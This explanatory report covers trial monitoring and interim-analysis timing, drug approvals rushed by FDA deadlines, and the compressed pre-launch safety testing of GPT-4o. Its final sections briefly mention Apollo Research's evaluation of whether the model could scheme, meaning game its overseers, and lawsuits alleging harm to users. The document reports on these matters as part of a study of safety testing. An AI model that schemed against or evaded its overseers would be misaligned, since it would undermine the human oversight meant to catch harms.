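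The denominator of the information fraction is a forecast, so if patients die faster than expected, the trial could use its whole budget before it is due to end. Planners can instead spend the budget by calendar time, as Lan and DeMets proposed in 1989. Proschan and colleagues describe a six-year trial whose planners expect 100 deaths. After one year, a sixth of the time has passed, so the threshold is 5.36. After two years it is 3.72. By then the investigators have raised their forecast to 150 deaths, but they do not need to recalculate the earlier threshold. The statistical relationship between two looks depends only on the ratio of their information, so the total cancels out.

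The spending function has to stay fixed. Suppose the z-score at the hundredth death is 2.5. This is above the Pocock-type threshold but below the O'Brien-Fleming-type one, so a committee that picked its function after seeing the result could declare success. If the committee always used the Pocock-type threshold at halfway and the O'Brien-Fleming-type threshold of 1.97 at the end, its overall false-positive risk would be about 3.4% instead of 2.5%.

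The more modest of the two possible lessons for AI reviews is therefore that planners have to fix in advance the standard of evidence that will apply whenever a review takes place, and make sure that nobody chooses the review dates because of the results. They do not necessarily have to fix the dates in advance.

### When the result decides the date

Suppose the z-score is 2.8 at the hundredth death, and the committee decides to meet again after ten more deaths because the result was so close to the threshold. The extra look comes when a lucky run is most likely to cross it. *Delayed effect asymptotic approximations and simulation* (2025), a tutorial on trial design, states that the standard calculations require the timing of looks not to depend on the observed treatment effect. A committee can move a look because a member is ill or hospitals are recruiting slowly without breaking this condition,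 but not because the treatment is ahead.

The spending function limits what the committee can gain by adding a look. Each extra look has its own threshold for stopping, which can be higher than the last one even if the committee meets again soon. In an example from Proschan and colleagues, the threshold is 2.68 when 60% of the information is available. If the committee looks again at 61%, the threshold is 2.73, so it has another chance to stop for benefit but needs slightly stronger evidence.

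In 1989, Lan and DeMets measured how much error rates still change when a committee alters the schedule in response to results. They considered trials with looks planned at 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the information. The committee doubled the number of future looks whenever the z-score came within 20% of the threshold without crossing it, as an anxious or excited committee might realistically do. With both the Pocock-type and the O'Brien-Fleming-type spending functions, the false-positive rate and the chance of detecting a real effect were almost unchanged.

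In 1992, Proschan, Follmann and Waclawiw considered someone who knew the interim results and wanted a false positive. In a trial with three looks, they fixed the first and last and had a computer search for the date of the middle look that would give the best chance of declaring success, given the results so far. For trials with more looks, they used a simpler search that still went beyond what a real committee would do. They reported that even this raised the false-positive rate by no more than about a tenth, for example from 2.5% to roughly 2.75%.

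DeMets and Lan describe the same 1992 paper more worryingly, writing that a determined abuser could double the false-positive rate. They add that with the most common spending functions, even choosing dates strategically did no more harm than could reasonably happen by accident. The two accounts are consistent if doubling the rate requires an unusual function, such as one that releases a large part of the budget soon after a look. Planners can avoid such a function, so the smaller figure is the better guide for an ordinary trial. People who helped develop these methods wrote both descriptions, but the result is mathematical, and other statisticians can check it.

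If the damage is so small, the rule against result-driven dates may seem fussy, and some monitoring boards evidently think it is. Proschan and colleagues report that boards may meet more often when the data approach a threshold, despite their statisticians' protests, and conclude that "ethics and practicality tend to trump statistical purity".

The 1989 and 1992 calculations assume that the person choosing the dates can change nothing else. They keep the spending function fixed and count every look. Someone who used a threshold of 1.96 at each of five looks and chose the worst spacing could reach a 22.6% false-positive rate. A sponsor who knew the interim results could also change the main outcome, as in FDA's example of the drug that shortened hospital stays, and no spending function would prevent that. The calculations therefore support giving a monitoring committee some freedom over its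 dates, but they don't show that a sponsor who knew the results could safely have the same freedom.

Even when false positives are controlled, trials that stop early for benefit tend to exaggerate how well the treatment works, because they tend to stop when the results are at a high point. According to Penn State, the earlier the decision, the larger this bias. If a trial planned for 200 patients stops after 25, its estimate could be badly wrong even if the treatment does work. DeMets and Lan suggest two looks before half the information is available, to catch serious problems or an unexpected early benefit, followed by two or three evenly spaced ones.

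### Why committees can look for harm more often

The methods so far protect against wrongly declaring that a treatment works. A look at which the committee may stop the trial only for harm can lower that risk but not raise it, because a trial that stops for harm can no longer end with a false claim of benefit. A committee may therefore review safety every month without using the error budget for benefit, as long as it does not declare success at those meetings. In a trial of bevacizumab for bowel cancer, the board reviewed summaries every two weeks of high blood pressure, blood clots, serious bleeding and severe diarrhoea, which early studies had suggested the drug could cause.

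Most AI safety reviews before a launch are also searches for harm, so the false-positive problem gives little reason to limit how often reviewers look at results. The problem does matter when a developer retests checkpoints until one passes.

Committees usually accept weaker evidence when they stop a trial for harm than when they stop it for benefit. Lan and DeMets wrote that trials of a new treatment against a placebo should have asymmetric thresholds, because investigators have no interest in proving that a new treatment is harmful. Once the treatment looks unlikely to help, there is little reason to expose more patients to it just to prove conclusively that it is harmful. The main exception is a treatment that doctors already use widely, because they may need stronger proof of harm before they stop using it.

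The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats would help patients after a heart attack. Two of the drugs were harmful, and the investigators stopped using them when less than 10% of the expected events had occurred. The spending function had let the board review the data at unscheduled times. For CAST II, which continued with the third drug, the investigators allowed a 0.05 probability of wrongly concluding that the drug was harmful and a 0.025 probability of wrongly concluding that it was beneficial.

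With the O'Brien-Fleming-type function, doubling the allowed false-positive rate from 0.025 to 0.05 lowers the threshold at the halfway analysis from 2.96 to 2.54. In the trial with 200 expected deaths, the committee could then stop for harm at a gap of about 25 deaths, compared with about 30 for benefit. Some committees use Pocock's thresholds for safety, which make it much easier to stop early. Others stop for harm once the trial is unlikely to show a benefit, or agree in advance on what balance of risks and benefits would justify continuing. Proschan and colleagues do not recommend a single rule for every trial.

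No single rule could cover every case, because the most important harms are often ones that nobody predicted, and a committee cannot set a threshold for those in advance. In 1998, one of 585 participants taking the diabetes drug troglitazone in a prevention trial died after liver failure. The number of deaths alone did not implicate the drug. The trial had four groups, so even if none of the treatments affected the liver, there was a one in four chance that a single death would fall in the troglitazone group. But FDA had already added a warning about rare liver injuries to the drug's label, and a panel of experts concluded that the drug had probably caused this one. The board recommended ending the troglitazone part of the trial, since the participants were trying to prevent a disease and did not urgently need treatment.

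A committee can still be disciplined when it investigates an unexpected harm. After the manufacturer of the painkiller rofecoxib withdrew it in 2004 because of heart problems, the board of a trial of a related drug, celecoxib, asked for a special review. The reviewers first ranked cardiovascular events, from deaths to broader groups that included events less certainly connected to the drug. They predicted that the difference between the treatment groups would be greatest for deaths and would shrink as they added other events. The results fit that prediction. Compared with the placebo group, the high-dose group had about six times the rate of cardiovascular death (six deaths against one) and 1.9 times the rate of events in the broadest group. The board recommended stopping the trial. Because the reviewers had predicted the pattern in advance, they were less likely to mistake a chance excess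 in one category for a real effect.

A lower threshold for harm will sometimes end the development of a drug that was safe. A committee that notices more blood clots in the lungs among treated patients, for example, should check whether other clotting events are also more common in that group before it warns of harm. If they are more common in the control group, the excess in the lungs may be due to chance. Checking takes time, and patients continue to receive the treatment meanwhile unless the committee recommends a suspension.

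## What happened in medicine when sponsors or deadlines set the timing

The calculations so far assume that planners fix a trial's dates and keep to them. In practice, sponsors have counted harms for a shorter period than benefits, announced results that newer data had already weakened, and ended trials for business reasons. Everyone kept to the schedule in the trials of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, but the decision to stop them still looked doubtful within months.

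### Two cut-off dates in the VIGOR trial

The VIGOR trial compared rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, with naproxen, an older painkiller, in about 8,000 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. Merck hoped to show that rofecoxib caused fewer ulcers and less bleeding in the gut. Doctors also reported heart attacks and strokes, but the trial's original plan did not include an analysis of them.

The rofecoxib trial's non-Merck authors later said that they had approved 10 February 2000 as the end of the trial and 9 March as the cut-off for reporting gut problems. Shortly before the trial finished, Merck added a plan for analysing cardiovascular events, with a cut-off of 10 February. The trial therefore counted gut problems, which rofecoxib was expected to reduce, for four weeks longer than the cardiovascular events it was suspected of causing.

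The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the results of a trial comparing rofecoxib with naproxen in November 2000. Five years later, its editors Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen reported in *Expression of Concern* that the data they had received omitted three heart attacks, all in the rofecoxib group. Including them raised that group's count from 17 to 20, compared with 4 in the naproxen group. The authors replied that the three heart attacks occurred after a cut-off fixed in advance. But a Merck memorandum showed that at least two authors knew about the extra cases more than four months before publication, early enough to mention them in the article.

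An early cut-off for counting heart attacks distorts the comparison between the drug's benefits and its harms. It does not by itself favour either drug in the heart attack count, because it applies to both groups and the missing weeks could have contained more heart attacks among the patients on naproxen. In VIGOR, the article made the reassuring claim that the excess of heart attacks was significant only among the few patients who should already have been taking aspirin for their hearts. The cut-off affected that claim because none of the three patients whose heart attacks were left out belonged to that group.

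The cut-off explains only a small part of what followed. Even without the missing cases, patients on rofecoxib had about four times as many heart attacks as those on naproxen, and the authors suggested that naproxen had a protective effect. That could not explain the results of APPROVe, a later trial that compared rofecoxib with a placebo, and Merck withdrew the drug in 2004 because of those results. The trial's final analysis, *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib*, counted 59 heart attacks, strokes and related deaths in the rofecoxib group and 34 in the placebo group.

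### AstraZeneca's announcement of March 2021

A sponsor can also keep to an agreed cut-off and still give the public an outdated figure. On 22 March 2021, AstraZeneca announced that its COVID-19 vaccine had shown 79% efficacy in a trial run mainly in the United States. According to BioSpace's *U.S. Officials*, the interim analysis covered 32,449 participants and 141 symptomatic cases of COVID-19.

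The trial's monitoring board had seen newer data. Nordic Life Science's *NIAID statement on AZD1222 US Phase III trial data* reports that the board wrote that night to AstraZeneca and two US government agencies, including the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), with concerns that the company might have used outdated information. NIAID made the objection public after midnight, in a statement that Michigan Public (2021) called unusual. It said the older data "may have provided an incomplete view of the efficacy data" (Gale, 2021). The board's letter soon reached the *New York Times*. According to ContagionLive's *NIAID, Review Board Challenges New AstraZeneca COVID-19 Vaccine Data* (2021), the board put the efficacy at between 69% and 74%.

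AstraZeneca replied that the 79% came from a prespecified interim analysis with a cut-off of 17 February. HCPLive's *AstraZeneca Responds to Outdated Data Claim* (2021) quotes the company as saying it had reviewed a preliminary version of the main analysis and found it consistent with the interim one. CIDRAP's *Officials reexamining AstraZeneca COVID vaccine data* reports that the company also agreed to give the board its most recent data. On 25 March, AstraZeneca announced an efficacy of 76%, based on 190 cases. The journal article that autumn gave 74%.

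The announcement came 33 days after the cut-off. Staff needed some of that time to confirm cases and clean the data, but the company had already had a preliminary look at newer results when it published the older ones. The company's final figure was at the top of the board's range, so the board's objection was sound, although a difference of five percentage points mattered little to anyone deciding whether to be vaccinated. The dispute probably reduced public trust in the vaccine more than the error itself would have.

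The agreed schedule determined when the analysis took place, but the company still announced the result while less favourable data were arriving. The board could only object, and the public learned of its objection quickly because a government agency was willing to publish it. In a trial with no public body involved, a board would have had to persuade the sponsor in private.

### A trial that ended for commercial reasons

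The CONVINCE trial tested whether a slow-release form of verapamil, a blood-pressure drug, was as effective as two standard treatments at preventing heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths. The plan was to continue until a set number of these events had occurred. The drug company Pharmacia acquired the trial's sponsor, G.D. Searle, in April 2000, according to HealthDay. Pharmacia then ended the trial about two years early. Henry Black, who led the study, told the Los Angeles Times (2003) that the company gave him "commercial reasons" and no further explanation.

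Wellbery, in *COER Verapamil Is Ineffective in Preventing CV Disease*, notes that the investigators had observed fewer than a third of the planned events. There were 364 events with verapamil and 365 with the standard drugs, but this did not establish that the treatments were equivalent. To show equivalence, a trial has to estimate the difference precisely enough to rule out any that would matter to patients. The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the amount of information, so with a third of the planned events it is about 1.7 times as wide as it would have been at the end. According to the American College of Cardiology's *Controlled ONset Verapamil INvestigation of Cardiovascular Endpoints Trial* (2010), nobody can tell whether a complete trial would have shown equivalence.

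Black was more optimistic about the drug. He told HealthDay that patients on verapamil had 18% fewer heart attacks and 15% more strokes, and that the trial was within a few events of showing that verapamil was better. That last claim is hard to believe, given the equal totals and the 30% higher rate of hospital admission for heart failure in the verapamil group. The remaining two-thirds of the events would have done much to settle the argument.

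If Pharmacia did not know how the groups compared, its decision to stop CONVINCE early made the estimate less precise but did not skew it. The company said so little that outsiders had no good way to check what it knew. CONVINCE is similar to an AI evaluation with a shortened testing window in that a commercial decision removed evidence without necessarily distorting what was left.

The company's decision also broke an understanding with the participants. In an editorial quoted by the Los Angeles Times, Bruce Psaty and Drummond Rennie argued that the company had deprived participants of the social benefit of contributing to science. According to the Sun Journal, they wrote that researchers have a responsibility that "transcends quarterly business plans". Catherine DeAngelis, who edited the journal that published both the trial and the editorial, said the decision was economically understandable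 but ethically wrong.

Sponsors have ended other trials early besides CONVINCE. In 1997 Hoechst Marion Roussel stopped a European trial of the drug pimagedine for financial reasons and told the trial's committees afterwards. Another sponsor stopped a trial of the heart drug Cardizem after 500 of a planned 7,000 patients had joined. A monitoring committee can recommend that a trial continue, but it can't fund the trial itself.

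### When the scheduled look gave the wrong signal

Aducanumab is an antibody that removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Biogen tested it in two identically designed trials, EMERGE and ENGAGE, each with more than 1,600 patients. The main outcome was the patients' decline over 78 weeks on an 18-point scale of memory and everyday functioning. Biogen scheduled a futility analysis for when about half the patients had completed the 78 weeks. A trial may be stopped at such an analysis if it is unlikely to succeed.

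Futility analyses often use conditional power, which is the chance that the trial will succeed given the results so far. To calculate it, statisticians must make an assumption about the results still to come. Suppose the earlier trial with 200 expected deaths has a single final test and a 90% chance of detecting the effect its planners hope for. Of the first 100 deaths, 53 occur in the control group and 47 in the treatment group. If the treatment effect stays this small for the rest of the trial, the chance of success is about 6%. If the treatment works as well from then on as the planners hoped, the chance is about 55%. A committee that stops trials below a 20% threshold would stop this one under the first assumption and continue it under the second.

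Biogen's rule allowed it to stop the trials if the conditional power was below 20% in both. The calculation assumed that the drug worked equally well in both trials and used their combined results to predict the remaining ones. Based on data up to 26 December 2018, both trials fell below the threshold, and on 21 March 2019 Biogen announced that it was stopping them.

By then the analysed data were 12 weeks old, and many more patients had finished. Biogen analysed the larger dataset and found that patients on the high dose in EMERGE had declined 22% less than those on placebo, a statistically significant difference, but that those in ENGAGE had not benefited. The company announced these results in October 2019 and suggested that more of the later patients had received the full high dose because the protocol had changed partway through.

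The combined calculation therefore relied on an assumption that turned out to be false. ENGAGE's results lowered the forecast for EMERGE, which looked considerably more promising on its own. The planners had fixed the rule in advance, and there is no sign that anyone manipulated it, but this did not guarantee that its assumptions would hold.

It is less clear that stopping was the wrong decision. Two trials of the same design had produced contradictory results, and the difference in EMERGE was about 0.4 points on the 18-point scale. In November 2020, FDA's outside advisers voted against accepting EMERGE as the main evidence that the drug worked. The agency approved the drug the following June because it removed amyloid, and Biogen discontinued it in 2024. Stopping early made it much harder to tell whether EMERGE's apparent benefit would have held up if both trials had run to the end.

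A committee could keep the schedule and still avoid some of this trouble by calculating each trial's conditional power separately, or by asking for an updated count before it recommends a stop that would be hard to reverse. For the same reason, committees commonly treat futility thresholds as advice. Continuing a trial past one uses money and patients' time, but it cannot raise the risk of wrongly declaring that a treatment works.

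### Drugs approved just before FDA's deadlines

None of these trials had a reviewer working towards a launch date. The closest thing in medicine is FDA's deadline for deciding on a new drug. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies pay fees towards the cost of FDA's reviews, and the agency commits to deciding on 90% of applications within a set time. This is six months for priority drugs, which promise a significant improvement on existing treatments. For others it was 12 months at first, and 10 months after 1997. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* points out that no law requires FDA to meet these deadlines, but missing too many could have cost it tens of millions of dollars in fees.

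In March 2008, Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter and his colleagues Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn published a study of these deadlines in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They compared how often drugs that the FDA had approved in the two months before a deadline, and drugs approved at other times, later left the market for safety reasons or acquired a black-box warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label. About 14% of the deadline drugs had one of these problems, compared with 3% of the others. The odds of a problem (the chance that it occurs divided by the chance that it does not) were about five times as high for the deadline drugs.

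CTV News listed some drugs that were approved just before a deadline and later caused trouble, including Vioxx (the drug in VIGOR) and Rezulin (troglitazone). Janet Woodcock, FDA's head of drugs, responded that the agency would not approve a drug that was not ready and could always refuse. Carpenter thought the deadlines were "kind of stand-ins for pressure" to approve. If so, extra days for review would not necessarily help on their own.

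Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reported that FDA also disputed the data and could not reproduce the study's numbers. Douglas Throckmorton, a senior FDA official, said the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before a deadline, whereas Carpenter had counted only a minority. The two sides may have been counting different deadlines. Carpenter measured from the first submission, but FDA gets a new deadline when a company reapplies after a rejection.

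In July, Carpenter admitted to some of the mistakes the FDA had found but said the agency's own records also contained errors, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. His corrected figures included more recent data and covered drugs approved between 1993 and 2005. Fierce Pharma's *Study reaffirms safety flags for last-minute meds* reports severe safety problems with 15% of the 88 drugs approved shortly before deadlines and 5% of the 226 others.

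Those percentages correspond to about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, and the odds ratio is about 3.4. With so few cases, the dispute over which drugs belonged in which group could change the result. If three of the 13 problem drugs had really been approved at other times, the odds ratio would fall to about 2 and the difference would no longer be statistically significant.

### The follow-up of 2012

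In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) returned to the question with more data. They first used 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008 to test whether the deadlines changed when FDA made its decisions. They estimated that a priority drug still under review was eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month, just before its deadline, as in the fourth. By the eighth month the approval rate had fallen almost twelvefold. There was no such peak before 1992.

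The most convincing evidence comes from 1997, when the deadline for ordinary drugs moved from 12 months to 10 and the peak in approvals moved with it. It is hard to see what else would have caused this, so the deadlines almost certainly affected the timing of decisions.

It is harder to establish whether the deadlines affected the quality of the decisions. This part of the study used 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007. A drug counted as a deadline approval if FDA approved it in the month of its deadline or the month before. The statistical model adjusted for the disease the drug treated, its submission year, the number of earlier drugs for the same disease, its priority status and how many drugs the company had already brought through the process. The ranges in the table are based on the study's reported standard errors.

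| Later event | Deadline drugs compared with others | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| New black-box warning | Odds 3.3 times as high | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | Odds 6.9 times as high | 1.5 to 32 |
| Safety alerts | 1.7 times as many | 1.1 to 2.6 |
| A dosage form leaving the market | Odds 1.5 times as high | 0.8 to 2.9 |

All four estimates point in the same direction, and the first three are statistically significant. But the range for withdrawals is so wide that the true effect could be modest or very large. The researchers also matched deadline drugs to similar drugs approved at other times. The results varied somewhat with the matching method, but none showed a statistically significant advantage for drugs approved near the deadline.

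Carpenter and colleagues suggest that the damage occurs at the end of a review, when the FDA settles the wording of the label and consults outside advisers. In a 2003 survey by government inspectors, FDA staff complained of having too little time to debate applications and of rushing to finish labels. Carpenter and colleagues found that advisory committees were less likely to review a drug before approval once there were deadlines. When they compared drugs approved right before a deadline with others from the same period, the drop was significant in only one of their two models. A hurried label could plausibly lead to a later black-box warning, since a more careful review might have put the warning there from the start.

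Nobody assigned drugs to deadlines at random, so the drugs may have differed in ways the model missed. In particular, the comparison group includes drugs approved long after their deadline had passed. FDA presumably noticed a problem with some of these, and the company had to supply more evidence before it won approval. Those drugs might have had fewer surprises later because FDA had examined them for longer, not because its reviewers were free of pressure in the final weeks. For an AI developer, the first explanation would suggest a longer review, and the second would suggest less pressure to finish on a particular day.

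In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argue that the 2012 study left out obvious confounding variables and contained several clear data errors. After correcting for both, they found that the relationship between deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli and Lanthier had also signed FDA's reply to the 2008 study, so they were defending the agency's record, just as Carpenter was defending his earlier finding. So few drugs had serious problems that reasonable choices about data and variables could well have produced either result. The link between deadlines and unsafe approvals is plausible, but the size of any of these odds ratios deserves little weight.

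### Deadlines that nobody imposed

Other researchers have since found a similar pattern around dates with no official significance. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, report that drug approvals around the world surge in December, at month-ends and before major national holidays. Drugs approved at these times were associated with more hospital admissions, life-threatening reactions and deaths, and the association was strongest for the drugs that regulators had rushed most. Writing for the Cato Institute, the same researchers report that 18.64% of approvals across the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea fall in December, more than double the average for the other months.

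This does not directly confirm Carpenter's result. *FDA rush to meet drug approval deadlines doubles adverse patient effects* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that Cohen and colleagues concluded that FDA's official deadlines did not cause the surge in adverse effects. They suspected targets that the regulators had set for themselves. An FDA spokesperson said that almost 40% of approvals came in December from the 1980s until the 1992 law, and that approvals had been more spread out since. The official deadlines may therefore have replaced one year-end rush with several smaller ones, because they run from the date of each application, while the year ends at the same time for every reviewer.

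This study is also observational, and adverse-event reports are an imperfect measure because doctors report only some reactions and cannot always tell whether the drug caused them. However, one objection to Carpenter's study, that difficult drugs may take longer and so end up close to their deadlines, is weaker here because there is less reason to expect difficult drugs to be ready in December in particular. If the finding is right, removing formal deadlines would not be enough to keep reviews from being rushed.

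In June 2025 the FDA announced a voucher scheme to review selected drugs much faster, aiming for decisions within one to two months. The first approvals under it came in December 2025, so those drugs have been on the market for less than a year. Withdrawals and new warnings usually take longer than that to appear, so a comparison like Carpenter's would not yet provide much evidence about the quality of the reviews.

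FDA's reviewers had far more time and authority than the outside testers of AI models. They get six months even for a priority drug, while SecureBio had four business days with GPT-6 Astra. The period starts when the company submits its application, so a company that wants to launch sooner has to finish its own work sooner. FDA can also refuse approval or let the deadline pass, and the drug stays off the market until FDA approves it. Its deadline is therefore closer to a guaranteed testing window than to a launch date that the developer sets alone.

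AI testers have much less time than FDA reviewers, but haste does not necessarily do more harm in AI testing, because the pressure also works differently. An FDA reviewer who runs out of time has to approve the drug, refuse it or miss the target, and missing targets can cost the agency money. An outside AI tester usually has no approval to give, and one who runs out of time reports on fewer tests. This probably leaves a gap in the evidence, and the developer then decides whether to launch without the missing results.

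## The safety testing of GPT-4o before its May 2024 launch

The people who lacked time to test GPT-4o were mostly OpenAI's own staff. OpenAI launched the model, which handles text, sound and images, on 13 May 2024. Two months later, journalists reported that the company had fitted its tests for catastrophic risks into one week. Much of what outsiders know about that week comes from unnamed sources, so the weight of each claim depends on who made it and how OpenAI replied.

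### The testing rules and the launch date

OpenAI had adopted rules for such tests on 18 December 2023, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), an entry in a database of AI policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* listed four risks to track: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and autonomy, which covers abilities such as acquiring resources without human help. OpenAI would rate each risk on a scorecard as low, medium, high or critical. If a model was rated high on any of them, OpenAI would not release it until safeguards had brought the rating down to medium.

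*OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that OpenAI was to run the tests at least every time the effective computing power used in training doubled. Testers would first train a copy of the model to be better at dangerous tasks, to see the most it could do. A new Safety Advisory Group would review the results. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* quotes the company as saying that the group would send reports to OpenAI's leadership and board at the same time. The chief executive appointed the group's members for one-year terms, according to *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*.

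GPT-4o was the first big test of these rules. OpenAI's leaders set a launch date in May, and by April a member of the preparedness team, which ran the tests, could see that time would be tight. He and the company's leaders, including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team member later described the preparations to the Washington Post, whose account the Sun Journal reprinted.

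In the weeks before the launch, the team rehearsed the tests so that it could start as soon as it had the model. It booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, and warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to analyse the results. Before the week of testing began, OpenAI invited employees to a party at one of its San Francisco offices to celebrate the launch.

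Of all the parts of this review, the fallback plan most resembles a clinical trial, because the people involved agreed how to respond to bad results before they had any. The plan also made bad results less disruptive, since the launch could go ahead with the older version. However, it could only help with problems that the testers found before 13 May.

OpenAI chose GPT-4o's launch date before it had the final test results, and the testers had to produce what evidence they could by then. Clinical trial planners also schedule analyses before they have results, but in an event-driven trial they set the analysis for when enough events have occurred, not for a fixed date.

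### What the Washington Post's sources said

The Post published its account on 12 July 2024, and the Washington Examiner summarised it the same day in *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week to meet new product launch* (2024). Three unnamed people familiar with the matter told the Post that some members of the safety team had felt pressure to rush. One said that OpenAI had planned the party before knowing whether the model was safe to launch, and added, "We basically failed at the process."

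The invitations are evidence of what the company expected, but they are weak evidence about the quality of the tests. Many employees also expected GPT-4o to pass, but were dismayed that OpenAI seemed to treat its new procedure as an afterthought.

The member of the preparedness team, also unnamed, said that a week had been enough to complete the tests and that the team had the full support of top executives. But he also said that the timing had been "squeezed", that this was not the best way to do the tests, and that the team was rethinking its approach. His confirmation that the tests took one week is the strongest evidence for that claim, since he had an interest in making the process look good.

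OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but recognised that the launch had been stressful for its teams. She said OpenAI had carried out extensive internal and external tests, had held back some audio and visual features to continue its safety work, and had committed to allowing more time in future.

William Saunders, a former OpenAI research engineer, described a pattern of rushing safety work to meet launch dates. He resigned in February 2024, so he knew the company's practices before GPT-4o but was not there for its final tests.

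Nobody quoted in the Post's account denied that the tests took a week. They disagreed about whether a week was enough.

### Nine days and a second persuasion rating

The Wall Street Journal published its own account on 27 September 2024. Employees described rushed launches and inadequate safety testing, according to Slashdot's *Turning OpenAI Into a Real Business Is Tearing It Apart*. Four days later, Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024) gave more detail in Fortune's *Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model*. They wrote that the Journal had already reported parts of the timeline, and that several of their own sources had confirmed it independently.

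One of Fortune's sources said teams had nine days to assess GPT-4o's safety and worked more than 20 hours a day. Nine days before the launch was 4 May. Both this account and the Post's could be accurate, because the Post's week may have covered only the tests for catastrophic risks and the nine days all the final safety work. Either source could also have been counting loosely.

The same source said that the safety teams pleaded with Murati for more time. She had sometimes delayed earlier launches at their request, over the objections of the commercial teams, but this time she said the date could not change. Fortune's sources said this was because OpenAI wanted to launch before a conference on 14 May where Google planned to present new AI features. OpenAI denied this and said that only its own safety and readiness processes determine its release dates.

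If Fortune's source is right, the safety teams could not extend a review already under way on their own. They could ask an executive to extend it, as they had before, but she was less willing to agree because of a competitor's schedule.

Kahn and colleagues also reported that the testing was not entirely finished or verified by the launch, although the safety team had preliminarily judged GPT-4o to be safe. The preparedness team member had told the Post that his team completed its tests. Both accounts could be true if the team ran every planned test but did not have time to check all the results.

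According to Fortune's source, a safety researcher found after the launch that GPT-4o seemed to exceed OpenAI's limit for persuasion, and told colleagues that the model might deserve a high rating. OpenAI's rules did not allow it to release a model rated high without further safeguards.

OpenAI confirmed that the later tests had produced higher ratings, but said that a methodological flaw had caused them and that the model's rating was medium. A flawed test should not count, no matter when someone discovers the flaw. But OpenAI judged the later tests after it had released the model, when accepting them would have meant admitting that it had broken its own rule. Outsiders would need a description of the flaw to judge whether the company was right.

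OpenAI also pointed out that hundreds of millions of people had used GPT-4o safely. This is weak evidence about persuasion, because if a chatbot slightly changed its users' political opinions, neither they nor OpenAI would be likely to notice without an experiment.

Complaints continued after the promise of more time. One of Fortune's sources said that many of Murati's teams thought OpenAI's next major model, o1, was not ready when it launched that September. Two members of the board's safety committee, Zico Kolter and Paul Nakasone, replied that o1's release had demonstrated rigorous evaluations. Similar complaints about o3 followed in 2025.

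### What the system card adds

OpenAI published its fullest account of the tests, the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), on 8 August, 87 days after the launch. The system card states that the company ran its preparedness tests throughout training and did a "final sweep" before the launch, but it does not date that sweep or say how long it lasted. The Safety Advisory Group recommended a rating of borderline medium for persuasion and low for everything else, which made the overall rating medium.

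OpenAI tested the persuasiveness of GPT-4o's text by measuring how far its articles and chatbot conversations moved people's opinions on political topics, compared with articles by professional writers. GPT-4o was not more persuasive overall, but it did better than the human writers in three of twelve comparisons. For the voice version, OpenAI surveyed more than 3,800 people. GPT-4o's audio clips shifted opinions 78% as much as clips of a human speaker, and its spoken conversations shifted them 65% as much as conversations with a person. Little of the effect remained a week later. OpenAI rated the voice version low risk for persuasion.

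OpenAI had registered the thresholds for these ratings in advance, which makes the medium rating more credible. In the card's account of persuasion, OpenAI does not mention the higher ratings or explain what was wrong with the tests that produced them. The framework can no longer be used to settle the matter because OpenAI removed persuasion from it in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that some critics objected to the change.

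According to the system card, outside red-teamers, who try to make a model misbehave, worked from early March to late June 2024, starting about ten weeks before the launch and continuing for about six weeks after it. In May, OpenAI released only the version that answers in text. All four phases of the red-teaming involved spoken answers, and the last used the voice mode of the phone app. Much of the later work therefore concerned a feature that the public did not yet have, which fits Held's statement that OpenAI had held some features back. The dates alone do not show that outside testing of the released version was only half done at launch.

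OpenAI evidently could delay a feature for testing. It did not delay the text version, even though the team responsible for assessing the model's most serious risks said the timing had been squeezed.

Two outside organisations, METR and Apollo Research, tested GPT-4o for dangerous autonomy only after the text launch, so OpenAI did not have their results when it decided to launch. METR gave the model 86 long tasks in software, hacking and research, and found no significant improvement over GPT-4. Apollo concluded that GPT-4o was unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming, which it defines as gaming the people or systems that oversee the model.

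### The one-week claim in the lawsuits

In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son Adam, who had talked to ChatGPT about suicide for months. They allege that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, moved the launch of GPT-4o forward to compete with Google, which "made proper safety testing impossible" (Los Angeles Times, 2025). They say the launch was originally planned for late 2024, according to Daily Citizen's *AI Company Rushed Safety Testing, Contributed to Teen's Death, Parents Allege*. PPC Land's *Parents sue OpenAI over teen's ChatGPT-assisted death* reports their claim that months of planned evaluation shrank to seven days.

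Other families have made the same argument. IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* traces the one-week claim through complaints filed in November 2025 to a suit by the Carrier family. Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) and *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) also use the remark about the launch party.

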